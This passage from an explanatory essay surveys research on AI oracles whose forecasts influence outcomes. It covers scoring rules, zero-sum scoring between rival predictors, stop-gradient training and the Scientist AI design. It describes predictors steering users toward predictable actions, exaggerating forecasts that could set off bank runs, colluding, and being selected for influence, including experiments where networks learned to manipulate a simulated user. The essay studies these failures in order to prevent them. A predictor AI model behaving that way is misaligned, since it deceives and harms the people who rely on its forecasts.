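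Hudson adds that a system trained this way needs more data as the probabilities get smaller. The method seems best suited to frequent, low-stakes decisions. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, use scoring rules of this type to train simulated agents on one such task, in which they repeatedly choose between actions based on clues.

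### Paying the predictor in results

Othman and Sandholm's result covers only symmetric rules. If everyone agrees that the bank should survive, the rule can favour survival. Suppose the oracle's forecast for the action taken is p, and its score is 2p − p² if the bank survives and −p² if it fails. When the true chance of survival is q, the expected score is 2pq − p², which is highest at p = q, where it equals q². The oracle therefore expects 0.5² = 0.25 if the central bank lends and 0.25² = 0.0625 if it refuses, so it does best by forecasting honestly and getting the loan approved.

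Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that every proper rule for an expert who recommends an action works like giving or selling the expert shares in the user's project. Here the oracle buys 2p shares, each worth 1 if the bank survives, for a total price of p². Each additional share costs more than the one before, so the oracle stops buying when the next share would cost more than its expected value. The size of the purchase reveals the oracle's estimate, and owning shares gives it a reason to recommend the best action. With several experts, the user must not let anyone short-sell shares, because a short-seller would profit from the project's failure.

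Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that such a rule can't strictly reward honesty about anything beyond the outcome's expected value to the user. When there are only two outcomes, that value is enough to work out their probabilities. But suppose the central bank values no run at 1, a contained run at 0.5 and a collapse at 0. If no run and a collapse are equally likely, the expected value is 0.5 whether the chance of a contained run is 90 per cent or 10 per cent. A central banker would prepare very differently for the two cases, but the oracle gains nothing by telling her which one she faces.

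Boeken and colleagues find a partial solution to this problem. If the user knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ, she can set the oracle's reward to her own utility plus an accuracy bonus that never exceeds Δ. The bonus rewards a full and honest forecast but is too small for the oracle to gain by steering her to a worse action. If the expected values of two actions in fact differ by less than Δ, the oracle might steer her to the worse one, but she loses at most Δ.

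All of these schemes require someone to say how much each outcome is worth, which is feasible for a bank's survival but very hard for broad questions. Hudson notes that the approach can also fail if outcomes change what the user values or her ability to report it. If the oracle's reward depended on how satisfied the central banker said she was, it would benefit from anything that made her report more satisfaction. More basically, a predictor that is rewarded more when the bank survives has a stake in the outcome, which building an oracle was meant to avoid.

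### Two predictors and a zero-sum score

Hudson's own solution is to ask at least two predictors and score each one relative to the others. For the action taken, predictor i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − [sum of s(pⱼ, q) over the other predictors] / (n − 1),

where s is the expected score under an ordinary symmetric, strictly proper rule, n is the number of predictors and q is the true chance. With two predictors, each gets its own score minus its rival's. A more predictable outcome raises both scores, so neither predictor gains by steering the user towards it.

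The user also needs a rule for when forecasts disagree. The simplest is to believe the most favourable forecast for each action and then take the action that looks best. The first version of the paper, Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), calls this rule "optimistic".

Suppose one predictor gives lending a 0.2 chance of saving the bank while its rival honestly reports 0.5. The central banker believes the rival and lends. The dishonest predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.916 and its rival's is −0.693, so the dishonest predictor's net score, after subtracting its rival's, is −0.223.

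Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can do better by changing only its own reports, the user takes the best action and every predictor is honest about it. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true chances. It goes roughly as follows:

- In equilibrium every predictor expects a score of exactly zero. With two predictors this is easy to see, because the scores add up to zero and either predictor can guarantee itself zero by copying the other.
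- Suppose somebody makes an action look better than the best action really is. The user then takes an action that somebody has exaggerated. Another predictor could tell the truth about that action without changing her choice, because she believes the most favourable forecast, and would expect a positive score.
- Suppose instead that somebody understates the best action. A rival could report it honestly, the user would take it, and the rival would again expect a positive score.

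Either lie would therefore give some predictor a reason to change its report.

Predictors can misreport what would happen after the other actions, within limits. With the logarithmic rule, a predictor in the bank example could put the chance of survival after a refusal anywhere between about 0.08 and 0.5. If it went below 0.08, its rival could exaggerate that chance to just over 0.5, get the central bank to refuse, and still have the better forecast. With the quadratic rule, the predictor could even report 0. The central banker therefore learns that she should lend and how likely the bank is to survive if she does, but not how much difference the loan makes.

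If she wants to know that too, she can randomise. Hudson shows that with several predictors she needs to randomise only over actions she would be willing to risk if she knew the truth. Unlike the method that divides scores by probabilities, this never requires her to take a catastrophic action just to keep the predictors honest.

Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with these incentives must be zero-sum. Developers are therefore unlikely to get them by accident.

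### Training against a copy

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised network set the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences chose actions at random, but was more likely to choose those whose forecasts it preferred. Training deliberately rewarded the predictor for its influence by including the effect of its forecasts on the user's choice when calculating updates to its network.

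The first experiment compared this training with two zero-sum versions. In one, the network competed against an identical copy of its own predictions. In the other, it made two slightly different predictions because dropout, a training method, switches off random parts of the network each time.

| Training | Accuracy for the action chosen | Accuracy across all actions | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
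| Ordinary score | Highest | Rose, then fell sharply | Levelled off early, at a lower level |
| Zero-sum, either version | Rose, but less | Kept rising | Kept rising |

The network with the ordinary score learned to do what the oracle does in the bank example. It got the user to choose predictable actions, which made its forecasts for the chosen actions more accurate, while its forecasts for the other actions got worse. The worse a forecast was, the more the network could improve its score by steering the user away from that action, so the effect reinforced itself.

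In the second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the user. Competing against an identical copy removed the manipulation about as well as training that ignored the forecasts' effect on the choice, which makes sense because the two produce almost the same adjustments. The version with two different predictions worked faster and left the user better off. The main results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the number of predictors and the way the user combined forecasts.

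These experiments show that a zero-sum score can remove an incentive the researcher built in. They don't directly test the theorem about a user who always takes the best-looking action, because the user in the experiments chose at random. The networks were also far too simple to cooperate with each other or exploit a secret.

### Collusion and unequal knowledge

Zero-sum predictors can't all gain by colluding, as companies can by fixing prices, because their scores always add up to zero. If both predictors reported that lending gave the bank a 0.2 chance, the central bank would refuse to lend, and both would score zero, as they would if both were honest. Either could then score 0.223 by breaking the agreement and reporting 0.5.

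Such a conspiracy is therefore unstable, but it doesn't lower its members' scores while it lasts. Oracles might join it if they cared about something other than their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) notes that earlier work on decision markets assumes that experts have no direct interest in the decision, and Hudson's theorem depends on the same assumption. Two oracles that both preferred the bank to fail, even slightly, could make it fail if they trusted each other.

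Identical copies wouldn't need to trust each other. An oracle that treats its own report as evidence of what its copy will report expects a score of zero whatever it says, so the score gives it no reason to be honest. Hudson's training method avoids this by holding the copy's predictions fixed while adjusting the network, but a capable model might still reason this way when people use it.

Unequal knowledge causes a different problem, because a predictor that knows more than its rival about one action gains if the user takes that action. Chen and colleagues describe this in a decision market, where experts earn points for improving on the previous forecast. A manager will hire the developer with the higher forecast, and the market gives developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and developer B 80 per cent. An expert who believes the true figures are 70 and 80 earns nothing by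 reporting them, because the manager hires B, whose forecast the expert did not improve. If the expert instead lowers B's forecast to below 70 per cent, the manager hires A and the expert earns points for improving A's forecast.

Hudson's optimistic rule stops a predictor from making an action look worse than it is, but not from making one look better. Suppose both predictors know that the bank has a 0.8 chance of surviving with a loan. Without one, its chance is 0.7, as the first predictor knows, but the second thinks it is 0.4. If both are honest, the central bank lends and both score zero. If the first predictor instead reports 0.81 for refusing, the central bank refuses, which lowers the bank's chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.7. The first predictor's logarithmic score then beats the second's by about 0.15 on average.

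Hudson acknowledges that the theory needs to cover predictors with different information, but thinks this matters less when both are part of the same model. The dropout experiment gives this some support, since the predictions differed and the network still didn't learn to manipulate the user. But those predictions differed because of noise within one network, whereas two oracles could differ because only one has seen the bank's accounts. Using copies of one model also makes the predictors more likely to coordinate, so fixing either problem may make the other worse.

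### When the report has other effects

Conditioning on the user's action removes the report's influence only if the report affects the outcome entirely through that action. Boeken and colleagues show that if we know only which variables can affect which others, an accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the report cannot affect the outcome in any other way.

One such route exists when the user describes her actions too vaguely. Hudson gives the example of someone who asks which restaurant to go to without saying what they would order. A forecast that they won't enjoy the meal might lead them to order something cheap. Similarly, a pessimistic forecast for "lend" could lead the central banker to lend less. The remedy is to describe each action in more detail. This can produce a very long list, but Hudson shows that the user can search it by repeatedly comparing one half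 with the other, so a thousand options would take about ten comparisons.

Depositors' reactions are harder to deal with. If depositors read that a run is very likely without a loan, they may start queuing before the central bank decides. Conditioning on their actions as well would be useless, because a run consists of their withdrawals. The central bank could prevent this reaction by keeping the forecasts secret, but a newspaper can't do that because it publishes its forecasts.

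Zero-sum scoring still helps a little here. Suppose the central bank has already refused to lend, the newspaper prints forecasts from two predictors, and depositors react to the average by the original reaction function. With the quadratic rule, neither predictor gains by exaggerating from 0.9 to 1, because the more predictable outcome helps its rival too. In the only equilibrium, both report 0.1. If both reported 0.9, one of them could switch to 0.1, lowering the average to 0.5 and the chance of a run to 0.476, which is slightly closer to 0.1 than to 0.9.

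This is lucky for the bank, but it happens only because the tipping point, 0.6, is more than halfway from 0.1 to 0.9. If the tipping point were 0.4, the only equilibrium would be for both predictors to report 0.9. Both forecasts would be accurate, and there would probably be a run.

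## Training a predictor without rewarding its influence

In most of the examples so far, the oracle calculates the expected score of every possible report and prints the one with the highest expected score. A trained oracle doesn't necessarily do this. The scoring rule determines which report scores best, but what a trained network prints depends on how the training process uses the scores to adjust it. Some common training processes would not push the newspaper's AI from an honest 0.9 to 1, even though 1 has a higher expected score.

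These processes treat the outcome as fixed and don't account for the possibility that a different report would have led to a different outcome. If the AI prints 0.9 and there is a run, they adjust the AI towards the report that would have scored better given the run.

### Adjusting only the report

As given earlier, the expected score changes with the report p at the rate G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p). The second term comes from the report's effect on the chance of a run. Leaving it out gives G″(p)(f(p) − p), which is positive if the report is below f(p), negative if it is above, and zero only at a fixed point. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson describe leaving out this term as putting a "stop-gradient" in front of the oracle's model of the world, because the calculation uses the current value of f(p) but treats it as a constant.

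The table gives both rates for the bank under the quadratic rule. A positive rate pushes the report up and a negative one down.

| Report p | Outcome treated as fixed | Effect on the outcome included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.64 |
| 0.3 | −0.22 | −1.02 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0 | +1.02 |

Training that accounts for the prediction's effect on the outcome pushes the honest reports of 0.1 and 0.9 towards 0 and 1, while training that treats the outcome as fixed leaves them unchanged.

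A developer doesn't need to know f to train this way. Suppose the AI reports 0.3, and each update moves the report by a hundredth of the slope of the score it just received. The report rises to 0.328 after a run and falls to 0.288 after a quiet day. Runs follow 24.6 per cent of reports of 0.3, so on average the report falls by about 0.002, which matches the middle column. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the same is true when developers train a network on outcomes in the usual way, so this kind of training tends towards fixed points.

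This method is called repeated gradient descent. Repeated risk minimisation takes bigger steps, replacing each report p with the report that would have scored best given the chance of a run that p produced. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, that best report is f(p), so repeated risk minimisation is the same as the repeated updating described earlier.

Smaller steps can make a report settle where bigger ones don't. In the earlier example of f(p) = 1 − p, where repeated updating alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, moving by 5 per cent of the slope each time takes the report from 0.3 to 0.38, 0.428 and 0.457, approaching 0.5. But small steps can't create a fixed point where there is none. Under the central bank's lending rule, every update raises a report below 0.5 and lowers one of 0.5 or more, so the report hovers around 0.5 without settling.

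As with repeated updating, the starting point largely determines which of several fixed points the training reaches, but luck also matters if the developer trains on single outcomes. From 0.59, the average update moves the report very slightly down, towards 0.1. But there is a 59 per cent chance of a run, and if one happens, a step of a hundredth of the slope would move the report up to 0.606, past the tipping point. Because this kind of training can still end at a harmful fixed point, Treutlein and Hudson say the safest oracles would predict only things they can't influence.

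They also describe the difference as a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses the report p to score well against a probability q, and the other chooses q to match f(p). If both parts choose at the same time, the equilibria are exactly the fixed points. If the first part chooses first and anticipates the second's response, it chooses the performatively optimal report. So an oracle could have a perfect model of how depositors react and still have no tendency to exploit it.

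### Regret and small traders

Another approach is to train the oracle to have little regret, meaning that no rival forecaster would have done much better. The behavior this rewards depends on how the rival's score is calculated.

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a rival forecaster who knows the oracle's report, p, and the resulting chance of a run, f(p), but not whether a run will happen. Both forecasts are scored against the same outcome. The rival does best by reporting f(p), so under the quadratic rule the oracle's expected regret, the amount by which the rival outscores it on average, is 2(p − f(p))². This is zero for a report of 0.9 and about 0.006 for a report of 1. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, average regret shrinks to zero exactly when the average gap between p and f(p) shrinks to zero. The reports needn't settle on one value, and could keep switching between 0.1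 and 0.9.

If the rival is instead scored on the outcome its own report would have produced, an honest report of 0.9 has a regret of 0.072, because reporting 1 would have scored 0.892 instead of 0.820. Training the oracle to minimize regret against that rival leads back to the performatively optimal report. The same happens if the rival is chosen in hindsight for having predicted every outcome correctly with complete confidence. That rival always scores 1 under the quadratic rule, so the oracle can reduce its regret only by raising its own score.

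A prediction market can also weaken the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose 100 traders with equal stakes each submit a forecast, the newspaper prints the average, and the quadratic rule sets each trader's pay. A trader who exaggerates by ten points moves the average by only a tenth of a point but pays the full penalty for a ten-point error.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that in equilibrium a trader's forecast differs from the true chance by at most the limit for a single oracle times the trader's share of the market. In one equilibrium of the bank example, all the traders report about 0.907 and the chance of a run is about 0.904. Similar equilibria exist near 0.1 and 0.6, and which one occurs depends on what the traders expect each other to do.

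If one trader has a large share, the average forecast can be quite inaccurate. The small traders will still be nearly right about the resulting chance of a run, so a depositor would do better to follow them. But if every depositor did that, the small traders' forecasts would move the outcome instead.

### The Scientist AI predictor

Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to a complete design, the Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from prior beliefs and a fixed dataset. The dataset treats most text as a record of what somebody claimed. For example, it records "The bank's chairman said in March that deposits were safe" as a fact about what the chairman said, and the predictor has to infer whether deposits were safe. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating the writers' goals.

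Nothing that happens after deployment may affect the training run that produced the predictor. This rules out reinforcement learning from real-world results and choosing between saved versions of the predictor by how well their published forecasts turned out. Developers may add later outcomes to the dataset for a successor. If those records include what the newspaper printed, the successor can learn how depositors react.

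Bengio and colleagues, like Heitzig, treat the published report as an intervention that can affect depositors but not the loans the bank has already made. The predictor must be able to answer "If the system publishes 0.3, how likely is a run?" and the same question for any other number. Given the prior beliefs and the dataset, each of these questions has a single correct answer, so the training target isn't circular.

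The circularity appears only in choosing which number to publish. The scaffold, Bengio and colleagues' name for ordinary code outside the predictor, makes this choice. It looks for a fixed point of the predictor's answers and, if there are several, picks one by the audited criteria mentioned earlier. Heitzig's rule for reporting a range could also serve as the criterion if the scaffold were allowed to publish ranges.

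If no such number exists, the scaffold can publish the number with the smallest mismatch. Under the central bank's lending rule, that number is exactly 0.5. The central bank then lends, no run occurs, and the forecast is off by 50 percentage points.

The scaffold also includes a guardrail that withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too far above the odds with no forecast. If the chance of a run is 0.3 with no forecast, printing 0.9 multiplies the odds of a run by 21 and printing 0.6 multiplies them by 3.5, while printing 0.1 cuts them to about a quarter. This works only if withholding the forecast is safe. Under the lending rule, publishing no forecast means no loan and a certain run. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where withholding a forecast is risky need a separate analysis.

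### Indifference to consequences

Bengio and colleagues propose a formal test for training that does not favour any possible future over another. Training is "consequence-invariant" if it scores and adjusts predictors in the same way after any relabelling of future events that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. The test applies to the training process and not to every predictor it produces, because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided mistakes.

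They use a number that goes up or down by one at each step to illustrate what invariance would mean for a finished predictor. When the published prediction is between 25 and 75 per cent, the chance that the number goes up equals the prediction, so every prediction in that range is accurate, as with the obedient depositors. Up and down are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant predictor that gives a 70 per cent chance of a rise at −3 must give a 30 per cent chance of a rise at 3. It therefore can't steer the number to 5 from both −3 and 3. But it could keep the number close to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

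The protection therefore depends on how much symmetry there is. A bank run and a quiet week have such different causes and effects that perhaps no relabelling swaps them. In that case the test doesn't show which one a predictor favours.

### The safety bound

Even if the training process has no preference, it could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount. They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training losses, and prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous one is at most the product of two factors:

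- the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training
- the most that training can multiply that share within a band.

If, say, at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band and training can multiply that share by at most a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. The proof is a few lines of arithmetic, so the safety case depends almost entirely on whether the two factors are small.

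Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made each of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the share is this small only because the calculation does assume it. A single false belief, such as that users never act on what a chatbot tells them, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. A predictor with that belief would count as dangerous, and the calculation doesn't show how rare such predictors are.

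The argument that training won't multiply the share of dangerous predictors by much relies on consequence-invariance, which means that training never responds to the consequences of publishing forecasts. Training could then favour dangerous predictors only through accidental correlations, for example if they also tended to fit the data in some distinctive way. The argument is plausible, but nobody can currently calculate the share before training or how much training would multiply it. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching narrow bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't establish it. Their paper contains arguments and proofs but no experiments.

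The safety case also depends on the ideal posterior being safe behind the guardrail, and on the prior beliefs and data being free of deliberate slant. Readers who doubt that the second factor is small can rely on a simpler result, that a predictor with enough computing power approaches the ideal posterior and becomes as safe as it is. But we can conclude little from this about a predictor that is still some way from that ideal.

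In the newspaper case, the bound offers little protection, because it covers only harms that require many coordinated errors, and one bad forecast could start a bank run. The bank's safety would depend instead on the scaffold's choice of fixed point and on how accurately the predictor answers questions about unpublished forecasts.

### How steering could return

Hudson lists four ways a predictor could come to steer outcomes even if nobody deliberately trains it to: selection among models, internal search, generalisation from historical data, and training that doesn't use gradients.

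Selection has the most experimental support. Suppose a newspaper group trains ten AIs with the outcome held fixed, uses each for a year, and keeps the one with the highest score. An AI that happens to be overconfident and prints a prediction of 1 will average 0.892, while an accurate one will average 0.820 or less. The group will probably keep the overconfident one, although its training never rewarded it for frightening depositors.

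In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built simple tests of whether a learning algorithm exploits its influence on its own future inputs. They found that adding meta-learning, where an outer process adjusts how the algorithm learns, can lead the algorithm to do this. Meta-learning and Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, sometimes failed the tests but passed when the researchers applied a countermeasure. In a simulated content-recommendation system, strong meta-learners also improved their performance by exploiting their influence.

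Q-learning would fail because it tries different reports and estimates the average score of each, and those averages include the report's effect on the outcome. In the newspaper example, the estimate would be highest for a report of 1. Oesterheld and colleagues note that policy gradients, another form of reinforcement learning, also bring back the incentive to influence the outcome, because they make a report more likely if it has scored well.

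The Scientist AI's rules forbid all of these methods and allow developers to compare versions only on measures calculated from the fixed dataset. A single developer could follow these rules. But newspapers that buy forecasts will probably compare suppliers by their track records, so the market could select for influence even if no developer does.

With internal search, a network learns during training to compare candidate reports before it answers. Whether this leads to steering depends on how it compares them. If the network holds its belief about the bank fixed while it compares reports, and then updates that belief to reflect its choice, the process can settle only at a fixed point. If it ranks reports by the score it expects after publication, it will print 1. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training doesn't reward the second kind of search. They add that a network using it to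 cause serious harm would have to make many coordinated errors or reveal its reasoning in the written explanations that the design requires. They concede that a network could have beliefs that it never puts into words. So far, both sides have offered only arguments.

The third worry is about models that learn only from historical data and then make forecasts that people read. Treutlein and Hudson argue that such a model may never learn to steer outcomes, because steering gains nothing on data it can't affect. But the same data also fit a model that would start to steer once it could.

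Hudson's experiments give some evidence for this approach. Networks that had already learned to manipulate the user did so less after further training that ignored the forecasts' effect on the user's choice, much as training on historical data does. Bengio and colleagues also propose creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the dataset. This would teach the predictor how its forecasts affect outcomes, while the scaffold would still choose what to publish.

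Finally, developers might one day build powerful models without using gradients. A process that kept whatever scored well in use would reward influence, as the newspaper group does, and developers couldn't prevent this by stopping a gradient because there would be none. The ban on learning from consequences would still apply, since Bengio and colleagues word it to cover any method of updating.

### Predictors that don't know they exist

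A predictor built with no model of itself could still give self-fulfilling answers, even if steering outcomes requires a predictor to know that its reports have effects.

Suppose two newspapers each have an oracle. The first oracle doesn't know that it exists, but it knows that the second paper's forecasts nearly always come true and that depositors read them. To forecast the chance of a bank run, it drafts a story about the coming week and revises the story until it is consistent. A story in which the second paper prints 0.3 is inconsistent, because the chance of a run would then be 0.246. Changing the printed forecast to 0.246 changes the chance again, so the oracle keeps revising until the two match, and it reports that fixed point as its own forecast. If the second oracle reasons the same way about the first, both papers could print 0.9 and both would be right.

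The revisions might not settle, but consistent stories are among the most plausible, so a good search would tend to find them. A search for the most plausible story might even select 0.1 or 0.9 over 0.6, because the outcome is less uncertain in a story where the second paper prints 0.9 and a run follows than in one where it prints 0.6. The system would then favor predictable outcomes even though it receives no score for them.

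An oracle that doesn't recognise its own computer may also have to model a copy of itself that models another copy, as described earlier. If the innermost copy runs out of computing power and prints nothing, the next one out predicts 0.3, the one after that 0.246, then 0.195, and with enough layers the answer approaches 0.1. Ordinary use could have the same effect if the newspaper asks for a new forecast every day and the oracle's data include yesterday's forecast and the reaction to it, since each forecast is then another step of repeated updating.

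These are thought experiments that assume the oracle uses particular forecasting methods. Removing the self-model might still make deliberate steering less likely, but it wouldn't control which fixed point the oracle reaches. The newspaper could instead ask the oracle to assume that nobody acts on its forecast or on any other trusted predictor's. That would break the loop if the oracle reasoned from the assumption, but its answer would have the same drawback for depositors as a counterfactual oracle's.
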